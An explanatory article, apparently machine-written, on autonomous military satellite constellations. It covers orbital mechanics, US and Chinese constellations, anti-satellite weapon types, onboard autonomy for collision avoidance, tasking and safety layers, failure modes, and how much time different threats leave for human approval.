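# Autonomous military satellite constellations and space arms control

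## What is a military satellite constellation, and how can it be attacked?

A satellite constellation is a group of satellites that work together as one system. Armed forces have used satellites since the 1960s to warn of missile launches, relay messages, determine positions and photograph the ground, and for most of that time they relied on a few large, costly spacecraft. In the 2020s the United States and China began to move much of this work to constellations of hundreds or thousands of smaller satellites. Ground crews cannot steer so many by hand, so software does a growing share of the steering, tasking and defence. Space arms control is the effort to use treaties and voluntary commitments to limit weapons in space and weapons that target satellites. Its central treaty dates from 1967, when only a few states had satellites.

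### Orbits, speed and fuel

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. For a circular orbit the necessary speed depends only on the distance *r* from the centre of the Earth:

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{GM}{r}}$$

Here *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the Earth. At an altitude of 550 km, a satellite travels at about 7.6 km/s and completes an orbit in about 96 minutes. Low Earth orbit covers altitudes up to about 2,000 km, where an orbit takes roughly 90 to 127 minutes. Higher satellites move more slowly and travel further, so each orbit takes longer. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, takes exactly as long to complete an orbit as the Earth takes to rotate once, so it stays over one point on the ground.

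The number of satellites a job needs depends largely on their altitude. A satellite in geostationary orbit has about 42% of the Earth's surface in its line of sight, and three or four cover nearly everything except the poles. A satellite at 550 km has only about 4% in its line of sight, and even when it passes directly overhead, it stays above the horizon for only about twelve minutes. Continuous coverage from that altitude takes at least dozens of satellites, and in practice often hundreds. But a satellite at 550 km is 65 times nearer the ground than one in geostationary orbit, so a camera of the same size picks out detail 65 times finer, and a radio signal goes up and comes down in about four thousandths of a second instead of a quarter of a second.

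Staying in orbit takes little fuel, but changing orbit can take a great deal, and very few satellites can refuel. Climbing from 550 to 600 km requires a change in velocity of only about 27 metres per second. Tilting the plane of the orbit requires far more, because the satellite has to redirect its whole velocity of 7.6 km/s. Tilting it by an angle θ requires a change of 2*v* sin(θ/2), where *v* is the orbital speed. For ten degrees this comes to 1.3 km/s, nearly fifty times as much as the climb. A satellite with ordinary chemical thrusters would burn more than a third of its mass on that turn. Electric thrusters need far less propellant but push so weakly that the same turn takes months. The Earth's equatorial bulge also slowly rotates orbital planes around the planet's axis, at a rate that depends on altitude, so a satellite can drift into a neighbouring plane using almost no propellant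 if it waits at a different altitude for some weeks.

Between thruster firings, only gravity and slight air drag affect the path of a satellite in low orbit. Anyone with a good radar can therefore predict its position days ahead to within a few kilometres, which makes the satellite a feasible target for a missile. The prediction fails as soon as the satellite manoeuvres, and trackers have to find it again.

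About 15,000 of the 17,316 satellites active on 26 November 2026 could manoeuvre, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026). Some 94% were in low Earth orbit, and Starlink, the internet constellation of the US company SpaceX, accounted for 11,177. The public catalogue kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell held 35,163 objects in total, including dead satellites, spent rocket stages and other debris.

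### What military satellites do

Missile-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. The United States keeps its current ones in geostationary and similarly high orbits and is moving the task to larger numbers of satellites in lower orbits (Huber 2026, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*). Communications satellites relay orders and data, and a small group of them, hardened against radiation, links the US leadership to its nuclear forces. Navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), broadcast time signals that receivers use to compute their position. Reconnaissance satellites take pictures, map the ground with radar or locate radio transmitters.

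Targeting combines all of these uses. A sensor finds a ship or a vehicle, and a relay passes its position to a weapon before it has moved far. Targeting also worries an opponent most. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Chinese military uses more than 510 satellites capable of reconnaissance, out of 1,506 Chinese payloads in orbit, and stresses that they improve its chances of detecting US aircraft carriers. As a rival with budgets to defend, the Space Force has a reason to overstate the reconnaissance count, but the total size of the Chinese fleet is easy to confirm from public catalogues.

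Coverage is one reason for the move to many small satellites, which cheap mass production and cheaper launches made affordable. The military argument is that a large constellation is more likely to survive an attack. If a force depends on five large satellites, five missiles can destroy them all. Huber writes that a constellation of several hundred can lose one satellite, or even a fraction of them, and still provide its service, which makes it "virtually immune" to missiles fired at single satellites. Huber adds that Chinese analysts see this resilience as a problem, because China's own war plans depended on hitting a few key nodes.

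This resilience applies to attacks that take out one satellite at a time. The satellites in a constellation share a design, software and a handful of control centres, so a flaw in any of these can affect every satellite at once. Whether large numbers also deter an attack is disputed.

### The main constellations

The US Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a satellite network in generations that it calls tranches. It launched 27 demonstration satellites in 2023 and 2024, according to Spaceflight Now's *New U.S. military satellite constellation takes shape with first launch* (2025). Tranche 1, the first generation meant for operations, is to have 154 satellites at about 1,000 km, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Development Agency completes successful launch of First Tranche 1 satellite*. Of these, 126 will form a Transport Layer, which relays data, and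 28 will form a Tracking Layer, which follows missiles. Two operations centres, in North Dakota and Alabama, will run all of them.

Much of this hardware is in orbit but not yet providing a working service. A launch on 16 July 2026 brought the Transport Layer to 63 satellites, half the planned number, but Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) described the laser links that should join them into a network as still inactive and unproven. In late August, Jewett's *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026) reported that checks on the July batch were going better after a slow start.

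Starshield is SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. It adds stronger encryption and can carry classified payloads, and the trade publication GovConWire reports that it also connects weapons, including attack drones that the United States used against Iran. The largest customer appears to be the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US agency that runs spy satellites, but Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026) notes that neither the agency nor SpaceX has confirmed on the record that the agency's new satellites are Starshields. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Starshield Statistics* (2026) lists 232 Starshields in orbit on 12 June 2026, most of them from NRO launches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* reports the agency's count of more than 160,000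 images and other data collections by December 2025, and its plan to build a system for tracking moving vehicles on the same foundation.

SpaceX is also taking over work that the Space Development Agency had planned to spread among several manufacturers. In May 2026 the Space Force gave the company $2.29 billion to speed up a relay constellation, the Space Data Network Backbone, with a fully operational prototype due by the end of 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the Backbone as a Starshield derivative within a network that will "link sensors to shooters". Early plans called for more than 480 satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force awards $2.29B deal to SpaceX to accelerate 'backbone' SATCOM network* (2026). The Space Force wants to stop paying for later tranches of the Transport Layer and use the Backbone instead. If Congress agrees, much of the Pentagon's data traffic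 will depend on one company.

Ordinary Starlink satellites also have military uses. In Ukraine, a service donated for civilians became a battlefield communications link. The company set its own limits on offensive use, and the Pentagon later bought the service under contract. Huber quotes Russia's response at the United Nations that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". A count of military satellites that excludes commercial ones will therefore miss some satellites that an enemy might attack.

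China's nearest equivalent is Guowang, a project of the state-owned China Satellite Network Group, which plans 12,992 satellites in two layers, one at about 500 to 600 km and one at 1,145 km. Both layers have laser links between satellites, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Launches 27 Internet Satellites as National Megaconstellation Reaches Polar Milestones* (2026). Launches are well behind schedule. China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article* gives launch targets of 310 satellites for 2026 and 900 for 2027. The launch list in Jonathan's Space Pages' *Xingwang Statistics* (2026) shows 113 operational-series satellites launched in 2026 up to 22 November, bringing the total to 249, of which 204 had reached their working orbits.

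Guowang's purpose is still partly unknown. Chinese news sources say its satellites can carry radar and cameras as well as internet equipment, so The Space Review's *Developing and testing China's Guowang constellation* expects it to be used for reconnaissance and navigation too. The article also examines a Taiwanese press report, from an unnamed source, that in February 2024 Chinese coast guard ships near Taiwan tested using Guowang to guide anti-ship missiles. Orbital data show that the nine test satellites then in space could have covered the nearby Miyako Strait for about eight and a half hours on the day of the reported test, with some unbroken stretches of 30 to 60 minutes. The test was therefore possible, but the data cannot show that it took place. A second Chinese constellation, Qianfan, had 239 satellites in orbit on 1 August 2026, 22 of which no longer worked (Jonathan's Space Pages,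 2026).

Europe and Russia have nothing comparable under military control. The largest European fleet is OneWeb, a commercial internet constellation with 660 satellites launched by the end of July 2026, according to newspace.im's *Commercial Satellite Constellations* (2026). The only Russian constellation among the thirty largest on that list has 61 small satellites that track ships. The European Union is developing a broadband constellation called IRIS², and the Russian company Bureau 1440 is developing one called Rassvet.

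### Ways to attack a satellite

An anti-satellite weapon is any means of disabling or destroying a satellite, from a jammer to a missile. The Secure World Foundation (2026), a US organisation that follows space security, finds that 13 countries are working on such weapons and sorts the weapons into five classes: co-orbital, direct-ascent, electronic warfare, directed energy and cyber. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to a Breaking Defense (2026) report on the foundation's work. These classes matter less for judging how dangerous an attack is than whether it comes from the ground or from orbit and whether the satellite works again afterwards.

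| Method | Launched from | Effect | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Ground or orbit | Reversible | A transmitter drowns a satellite's signals, or its operators' commands, in noise. |
| Dazzling | Ground or orbit | Reversible | A laser floods a satellite's camera with light for as long as the beam is on it. |
| Cyberattack | Ground | Either | An intruder in the control network or the satellite's software interrupts the service, or misuses the controls to ruin the satellite. |
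| High-power laser or microwave beam | Ground or orbit | Destructive | The beam burns out sensors or electronics. |
| Direct-ascent weapon | Ground | Destructive | A missile from the Earth hits the satellite without entering orbit itself. |
| Co-orbital weapon | Orbit | Mostly destructive | A weapon already in orbit approaches its target or fires at it from there. |
| Nuclear explosion | Ground or orbit | Destructive | Radiation damages satellites over a wide region, whoever owns them. |

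The two kinds of physical strike need different amounts of fuel. A direct-ascent missile only has to reach the right place at the right second, and the satellite's own speed causes most of the damage. A co-orbital weapon designed to come alongside its target has to match the target's orbit, including the tilt of its orbital plane. Changing that tilt takes a lot of fuel, so the weapon's owner usually has to launch it into nearly the right plane.

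Four states have destroyed their own satellites with direct-ascent weapons: the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 (Huber). All these strikes made debris. Actual hostile use, by contrast, consists mostly of reversible or deniable interference, according to New Space Economy's (2026) summary of the foundation's report. In the most common form, jammers on the ground drown out GPS signals for nearby receivers without affecting the satellites.

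The categories are not always clearly separate. A laser that dazzles a sensor at low power can permanently blind it at higher power, and an operator whose satellite stops responding may not know at first whether the cause is jamming, hacking or a broken part. Close approaches, in which one satellite deliberately manoeuvres near another, are even harder to classify because inspection, repair and some co-orbital attacks all require them.

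### Militarising space and placing weapons there

Militarising space means using it for military purposes, which armed forces have done since the first communications satellites (Simonen, Ayala Arboleda and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies*). A satellite that guides a bomb is part of a war but is not itself a weapon. Weaponising space means putting into orbit things that can themselves do damage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not strictly prohibit other kinds of weapon there.

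The Soviet Union tested satellites that chased and blew up other satellites as early as 1968. For decades, governments treated weapons in orbit as something to test or to suspect other states of having. Then in September 2026 the United States said it had weapons in orbit, and in October China fired one from a satellite. *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, already presents deployment as a fact.

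Governments still have no common definition of a space weapon, and Simonen and colleagues note that some doubt whether one is necessary. A definition would be hard to write because one limited to objects in orbit would leave out the jammers and missiles on the ground, which account for nearly all the interference and destruction so far. Extending it to every object able to disable a satellite would include any repair craft with a robotic arm and, strictly speaking, any satellite with enough fuel to ram another.

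## Which decisions do satellites already make by themselves?

On many satellites, software already maintains the orbit, avoids other objects and forwards data without waiting for approval. These decisions come too often for people to approve each one. People keep more control over what a satellite observes. The public knows least about the two decisions that matter most in a war, which are passing a target to a weapon and evading an attacker.

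Engineers classify autonomous systems by the human operator's role. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves; one with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One satellite can combine the two. For example, its software may correct its orbit by itself but need permission to approach another spacecraft. A human on the loop has real control only if warnings come early enough and contain enough information for the person to decide whether to intervene.

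None of this requires machine learning. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experimental program ran NASA's Deep Space One probe, launched in 1998, without human supervision for a combined 24 hours. Most software that controls satellites today still follows rules that engineers wrote.

| Task | Who or what decides today | Stage |
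|---|---|---|
| Station-keeping | People set the orbit; on Starlink, software on board plans the burns | Routine |
| Collision avoidance | Software on Starlink; people at many other operators | Routine |
| Routing of data | Network software | Routine on commercial networks; US military laser network still unproven |
| Choosing what to observe | People set priorities and plan on the ground | Learned assignment across a constellation: simulation |
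| Recognising objects in images | Mostly computers and analysts on the ground | Filtering on board: demonstrated in orbit |
| Handing targets to weapons | Networks relay the data; the share of automatic decisions is not public | US networks under construction |
| Defensive manoeuvre | Avoidance software reacts to any predicted near miss | Learned evasion of a pursuer: simulation |

### Holding an orbit and avoiding collisions

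Starlink satellites plan their own thruster burns to stay on a path that SpaceX sets, according to the company's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022). Air drag and the uneven pull of the Earth's gravity slowly push a satellite off this path, and the software on board decides when to fire the thruster to bring it back. SpaceX plans the path weeks ahead to keep the satellite out of an ellipsoid around each crewed space station. The ellipsoid extends 5 km up and down, 40 km to each side and 1,000 km ahead and behind.

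Automatic collision avoidance handles the encounters that this planning misses, and it starts with tracking data. A Starlink satellite finds its own position with a satellite-navigation receiver. Data on other objects comes from the US Space Force, from operators who share their planned trajectories, and from Starlink's star trackers, small cameras that work out a satellite's orientation by recognising stars. Together, nearly 30,000 of these cameras also detect passing objects about 30 million times a day, according to *Stargaze*, SpaceX's description of the system that combines these detections.

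Software then compares the predicted paths and warns any satellite that would pass close to another object. The Space Force repeats its screening only every eight hours, so an operator that relies on it has to share a planned manoeuvre about 16 hours ahead to allow for one missed round. SpaceX's own platform typically returns a result in less than a minute, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*.

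The next step is to calculate the probability of a collision. Nobody knows either object's position exactly, so the software works with a spread of possible positions and adds up the part of it in which the two bodies would touch. Suppose the uncertainty σ is the same in every direction, the combined radius *R* of the two bodies is much smaller than σ, and the predicted miss distance is *d*. The probability is then approximately

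$$P\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

For a combined radius of 10 m, an uncertainty of 100 m and a predicted miss of 300 m, the collision probability is about 1 in 18,000. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, so most operators would not move their satellite. A Starlink satellite would move, because its threshold is 3 in 10 million, as SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the constellation.

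Above the threshold, the satellite plans and carries out a burn. The burn can be tiny if it happens early. Changing the satellite's speed by one centimetre per second slightly alters its orbital period, so after one orbit it is about 170 m from where it would otherwise have been.

SpaceX usually moves its own satellite, whatever the other operator does. If another company's satellite is climbing or descending through Starlink's altitude, the two operators typically agree that that satellite will manoeuvre early and the Starlink satellite will act shortly before the encounter if a risk remains. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in six months.

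SpaceX describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another company's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite changed course, and the predicted distance between them fell to about 60 m. Its operator had not shared its plans. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned its own burn. SpaceX says the response might have failed if it had required human approval. The timing alone does not prove this, since about four hours were left before the encounter.

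The number of manoeuvres is a better argument. Starlink satellites made 207,152 between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. Each second-generation satellite manoeuvred at a rate of about 46 times a year. The total for the previous half-year was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, a Space.com report. Part of the long-term growth reflects caution. SpaceX had lowered its threshold for manoeuvring by mid-2025, which makes older counts hard to compare, according to De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

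Starlink's *Satellite Operators* says that avoidance staff are on call around the clock, but the company's account of the 2025 case implies that they are "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the satellites without approving each burn. Supervision seems to have been closer at the start. After a Starlink satellite came close to the European satellite Aeolus in 2019, The Space Review quoted a company representative who said that controllers on the ground double-checked the satellites' decisions.

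Almost all that outsiders know about these details comes from SpaceX. In Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*, McDowell welcomed the company's fuller explanation but said it came "a couple years later than it could have". The count for the regulator also covers only Starlink, not the government's Starshields.

Elsewhere, people are more involved in the decision. *Collision avoidance*, a page by the German space agency DLR, says that software at the German Space Operations Center helps a team of specialists assess each close approach, and the centre uploads a manoeuvre to the satellite if one is necessary. Operators may coordinate with each other by phone and email, and NASA says a manoeuvre may take several days to plan and carry out. NASA has worked on faster, automated coordination with Starling, a group of four small satellites at the same altitude as Starlink.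 Both fleets manoeuvre automatically, so if they didn't exchange plans, one satellite could move into another's new path.

### Routing data and choosing what to observe

Satellites in a network move in and out of each other's reach, so the best route for a message keeps changing. Because orbits are predictable, planners can calculate in advance when links will be available. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting schedule as a contact plan. It lists which pairs of satellites or ground stations can connect, when, at what data rate and with what delay. Routing software uses the plan to choose a path for each message without human approval. Commercial constellations with laser links do this routinely.

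Planners on the ground have traditionally decided well in advance what a satellite should observe. With hundreds of satellites, this becomes a problem of assigning tasks to satellites when each choice affects what a satellite can do next. *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi, 2024) describes a simulation of 324 satellites at an altitude of 550 km and 450 tasks at random points on the ground. The tasks represented internet users needing coverage, but choosing places to photograph is a similar problem. About a quarter of the tasks counted five times as much as the rest.

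Each satellite's software received data on the ten nearest tasks, the ten nearest satellites, its own previous task and its battery. It could choose one of the ten tasks or none, which in practice meant recharging. A step of work used a fifth of a full battery and a step of recharging restored a tenth, so a satellite could work for at most 36 of the 100 steps in a run. A satellite whose battery ran out earned no more points. A satellite lost points for changing tasks, because a real one would have to turn.

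The method uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error: it acts in a simulation, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Here the software learned to estimate *Q<sub>ij</sub>*, the total future score that satellite *i* can expect if it takes task *j* now. A conventional algorithm then picks the combination with the highest sum:

$$\max_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}Q_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

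The value of *x<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if satellite *i* gets task *j* and 0 otherwise. Every satellite gets one task, and no task goes to more than one satellite.

A small test with three satellites shows why the satellites do not simply choose for themselves. One satellite's choice determined what all three could earn in the next round. If it kept taking the task worth most to itself, the group ended up earning 3.2 points a round, compared with 6 if it took a less valuable task. Two established methods in which each satellite learned independently settled on the task worth most to that satellite, while the new method found the choice that earned the group more.

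In the large simulation, the new method scored 20 to 50% higher than the alternatives. Satellites that learned independently kept their batteries charged but often picked the same task as another satellite. A conventional planner assigned tasks consistently but drained the batteries long before the simulation ended. The new method avoided both problems.

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows only one satellite per task and ignores interference between radio beams. It also requires the satellites or a central computer to exchange the estimates. A military operator might well want two satellites to watch the same ship, and an opponent would try to jam the links between satellites.

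In *Reinforcement Learning-enabled Satellite Constellation Reconfiguration and Retasking for Mission-Critical Applications*, El Alami and Rawat (2024) simulated a constellation of 24 GPS satellites in which the remaining satellites had to take over the work of failed ones. The best reinforcement learning method averaged a score of 86.5, compared with 25.75 for spreading the work evenly, which is an easy baseline to beat.

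In a system like Holder's, people would still set the value of each task, but they would have less control than if they approved a list of pictures. Raising one region's priority could change hundreds of assignments that nobody looks at individually.

### Recognising objects, passing on targets and evading attackers

A satellite can take more pictures than it has time to transmit. Wang reports that single satellites have already shown in orbit that they can discard cloudy images and send the most useful data first. This saves transmission time, but if the software mistakes smoke for cloud and deletes the picture, no analyst will ever see it.

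China is building satellites specifically for computing in orbit. In May 2025 it launched the first twelve satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the company Guoxing Aerospace and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. They carry AI processors and laser links so they can analyse data together and send down only the results. This does not show that the satellites choose their own targets or manoeuvres. In SpaceX's report to the regulator, three of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often belong to the same two operators. Starlink satellites made 4,240 manoeuvres in six months to avoid those three objects.

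Before an attack, someone or something has to detect an object, identify it, choose a weapon and authorise its use. The Space Force presents its new networks mainly as relays that carry tracking data to weapons quickly, and it has not disclosed how many of the decisions between detection and attack it will leave to software. US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves every shot. The pressure to automate that approval is greatest in missile defence, for which the United States is developing a command system under its Golden Dome programme.

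Ordinary collision avoidance already does some of what a defensive manoeuvre requires. It responds to a predicted near miss whether the other satellite is off course or hostile, so the Starlink satellite in the 2025 case would have moved the same way if the other operator had meant harm. But the calculation assumes the other object will stay on its predicted path. An attacker can correct its course after every dodge, and the outcome then depends largely on fuel and timing.

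Researchers study such contests as pursuit-evasion games. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng et al., 2026) reviews several, including duels in geostationary orbit and fights between swarms. All the learned strategies it describes come from simulations, and the results hold only for the kinds of opponent, information and team sizes that each study tested. In the geostationary duels, for example, both sides share orbital information, which a real attacker would try to prevent.

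### Learned controllers and the safety layer around them

Reinforcement learning can also control a single spacecraft directly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory explored this in a three-year programme called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). Its main test problem was flying one or more small spacecraft around another satellite to inspect it. Repair craft and some co-orbital weapons must also be able to manoeuvre around another satellite.

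In the STARS design, a neural network trained in simulation proposes commands to the thrusters. Before a command reaches them, a second program, the run-time assurance layer, checks it and alters it if it is unsafe. Engineers often cannot completely verify a complex neural network, but they can write and check the rules of the assurance layer.

Each rule is a function *h* of the spacecraft's state *x* that stays at zero or above as long as the spacecraft is safe. For a minimum distance, *h* is the current distance minus the minimum. The main version of the layer looks for the command *u* closest to the proposed command *u*<sub>des</sub> that respects every rule *i*:

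$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i(x,u)+\alpha(h_i(x))\ge 0$$

The term *ḣ<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α is a function that grows with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the spacecraft may use it up. If the rule allows it to lose one hundredth of the remaining margin per second, it may approach at 1 m/s with 100 m to spare, at 0.1 m/s with 10 m, and not at all at the limit. For a rule that does not fit this form, such as a fuel budget, the layer switches to a backup controller.

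STARS handled 14 such constraints at once, including constraints on speed, temperature, battery charge and distance. One required a path that would stay clear of the other satellite even if the thrusters failed. The human operator is on the loop, and sets the limits and can override the network with scripted commands. Before and during a mission, the operator can also choose among several trained networks, such as one that saves fuel or one that acts more aggressively.

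The researchers tested the system on drones that imitated orbital motion inside a cage. The system stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. They also ran it on the kinds of commercial and radiation-tolerant processors that satellites can carry. The networks and most versions of the safety layer needed less than two milliseconds per decision, easily fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second.

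Hobbs and colleagues report several weaknesses. Unless the training penalised each intervention by the safety layer, networks that trained with it flew into risky situations and depended on it to prevent accidents. In one experiment with three inspecting spacecraft, a collision was "effectively guaranteed" if two waypoints were less than 250 m apart and the spacecraft's paths were likely to cross. The team had also hoped to let operators change the balance between goals during a mission, but the technique was not mature enough. Experienced operators had not yet tested the interface, so nobody knew how well a person could supervise the system.

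The safety layer enforces only the rules written into it. The published rules protect the spacecraft and its neighbours from damage, and none covers how another government might interpret a close approach.

Very few learned controllers have flown in space. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft and found only two separate demonstrations in orbit, published in 2025 and 2026. In one, a learned controller turned InnoCube, a satellite about 30 cm long, to point in a new direction. The controller came within one degree of the target on each axis in all seven trials. The satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven, though the comparison is only rough.

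The other demonstration used Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Its first attempt to return to its dock triggered a safety recovery. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. When undocking, the robot stopped short of the intended half metre but within the accepted error. In both demonstrations, people chose the goal and the software only controlled the movement.

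### How automated control fails

A controller trained in simulation may fail if real thrusters, sensors or disturbances differ from the simulated ones. Lu and colleagues put 131 of the 203 papers they reviewed in a category made up mainly of simplified or unspecified simulations, so most reported successes provide little evidence about this risk. Older kinds of automation can fail in similar ways. After a series of faults in 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft, which followed pre-programmed instructions, collided with the satellite it was supposed to approach.

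Rare situations are a particular problem for learned controllers, which have few examples of them to learn from. Such situations would be more common in a war, because an attacker who knew roughly how a controller had been trained would look for situations its training had not covered.

Even a perfect controller can make wrong decisions if its data is corrupted. Radiation in orbit can flip bits in a computer's memory, and Wang warns that this sometimes changes results without any visible fault. Bad data also comes from other operators. SpaceX complains that some publish physically implausible trajectories, such as one that would take a satellite in a stable circular orbit into the ground, and that some publish nothing for long periods.

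Some operators also understate the uncertainty of their predictions, which is harder to notice. In the earlier example of a 300 m miss, halving the stated uncertainty from 100 m to 50 m cuts the calculated collision probability from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 3 billion, so a Starlink satellite would no longer move out of the way.

An enemy could deliberately publish misleading trajectories. Independent tracking such as Stargaze offers some protection, but the software still has to select which source to use, and SpaceX regards an operator's own trajectory data as the most authoritative.

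The most serious failure for a large constellation may be a fault in the software that all its satellites share, because having more satellites does not protect against it. On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX blamed on internal software that runs the core of the network. The satellites were unharmed, but a similar fault in the collision-avoidance software could leave thousands of them unable to move out of the way.

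Wang recommends releasing updates in stages, keeping a record of them and making sure operators can return to the previous version. A staged release lets operators catch a fault while it affects only a few satellites. But it takes time, and an operator under cyberattack may want to install a fix on the whole constellation at once.

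## When is there no time for a human decision?

An attack in orbit can leave too little time for a person to approve a response, but this happens less often than people often suggest when they cite the delay in signals travelling at the speed of light. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* (2026) describes a US missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit that detects another spacecraft closing in fast and has only seconds to dodge or defend itself. An operator on the ground would have to notice the threat, work out the geometry, get approval from superiors and send a command, all with a "massive light-time delay". The article concludes that human control in real time becomes "physically impossible".

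### Signal delay, lost contact and slow approval

Signal delay takes up a small part of the time available, even if a satellite has only a few seconds to respond. Light takes 0.12 seconds to reach geostationary orbit, so a warning and the command sent in response take about a quarter of a second in total to travel. A satellite on the far side of the Earth from its control centre may have to relay its signals through a second geostationary satellite, raising the delay to about 0.4 seconds each way. By comparison, a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

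Lost contact is a more serious obstacle. A satellite in low orbit may be out of reach for well over an hour between its short passes over a ground station. Working laser links between satellites can close these gaps. Jamming can cut off a satellite in any orbit, and The Space Review notes that the delay is then practically infinite. A satellite without contact can act only on instructions it already has.

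When the communications link works, people are usually the slowest part of the chain. NASA's avoidance manoeuvres can take days. *Space-based Missile Defense*, by the MIT physicist Wright (2026), allows only 30 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile once computers have worked out how to hit it, but that figure is an assumption and does not come from tests of real crews. Approval time depends largely on preparation and organisation, and rehearsal and delegated authority can shorten it.

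The number of decisions can also make individual approval impossible. According to The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, no process with a human in the loop could keep up with all the routing and allocation choices that a crisis generates. This is a good reason to let software decide whose data goes first, but a weaker one to let it decide on attacks, because there would be far fewer of those except in a large missile war.

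### How much time five threats leave

| Threat | Time available | Time needed | Room for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow co-orbital approach | Hours to days | Minutes to hours for a prepared team | Ample, until the other satellite is close |
| Direct-ascent missile rising to low orbit | About 6 to 15 minutes | Up to a minute to detect it, then time to approve and dodge | Enough to approve a prepared response |
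| Boosting solid-fuel missile that an interceptor must hit | About 3 minutes | 45 seconds to find a shot, then about 100 to 130 seconds of flight | About 30 seconds, at a high cost |
| Crossing at up to 15 km/s | Days on a predictable path; minutes or seconds after a late change of course | Minutes or more to detect the change and dodge | Often none after a late change |
| Laser or jammer | None before the beam arrives | Seconds to close a shutter or change frequency | Only afterwards |

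A satellite that approaches from 100 km away at 10 metres per second takes nearly three hours to arrive. The other side can use that time to watch it, contact its owner or move away. The few seconds described in The Space Review are realistic only if the attacker is already close or unusually powerful. A spacecraft that accelerates at a tenth of the Earth's gravity takes about 45 seconds to arrive from 1 km away. From 100 km, it would take seven and a half minutes and use a lot of fuel. People therefore make the most important decision much earlier, when they choose how close another satellite can come before they respond.

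A direct-ascent missile leaves less time. Fox News reports that such an attack could destroy satellites within 10 to 15 minutes of launch. The minimum for low orbit is shorter, since a missile fired almost straight up with just enough speed to reach 550 km gets there in six or seven minutes. A missile aimed at geostationary orbit would normally need four hours or more. The Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack* notes that the launch is easy to detect and attribute.

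That leaves about five minutes for a person to approve a dodge by a satellite in low orbit. Removing the person might not save the satellite, and a stronger thruster would help more. If its electric thruster can change its speed by 0.2 millimetres per second every second, the satellite would move only 9 metres from its old path in five minutes, and a homing missile could easily correct for that.

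Fast crossings are the strongest argument for automatic evasion. Two satellites that meet head-on in low orbit approach each other at about 15 km/s, so a sensor that first detects the other object at 100 km gives less than seven seconds' warning. Trackers normally predict such encounters days ahead, but an attacker can change course late. If the attacker would otherwise miss by 10 km and can change its speed by 10 m/s, it has to start manoeuvring about 17 minutes before the encounter. With 100 m/s, it can wait until less than two minutes before. The defender has to notice the change, calculate the new path and move within that time.

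Neither a person nor a computer can respond to a laser or a jammer before its beam reaches the satellite, because the beam travels at the speed of light and no warning can arrive sooner. Once it arrives, software can close a camera's shutter or switch to another frequency. These steps are harmless and easy to undo, so they need no human approval. Attacking the laser or jammer is a separate decision, and people can take longer to make it.

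### What 30 seconds cost in missile defence

The hardest case for human control is a space-based interceptor, a satellite-carried projectile that has to hit a ballistic missile in flight. Golden Dome is meant to include interceptors that strike during the boost phase, while the missile's engines are still burning.

Wright assumes a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds. Warning satellites need about 30 seconds to detect it reliably, by which time it has climbed to about 7 km. Computers need another 15 seconds to estimate its path and find an interceptor that can reach it. The interceptor must hit at least five seconds before the engines stop, because after that the warhead is going nearly fast enough to reach its target. An interceptor fired at the first opportunity, 45 seconds after launch, has 130 seconds to arrive, or 100 seconds if people take 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

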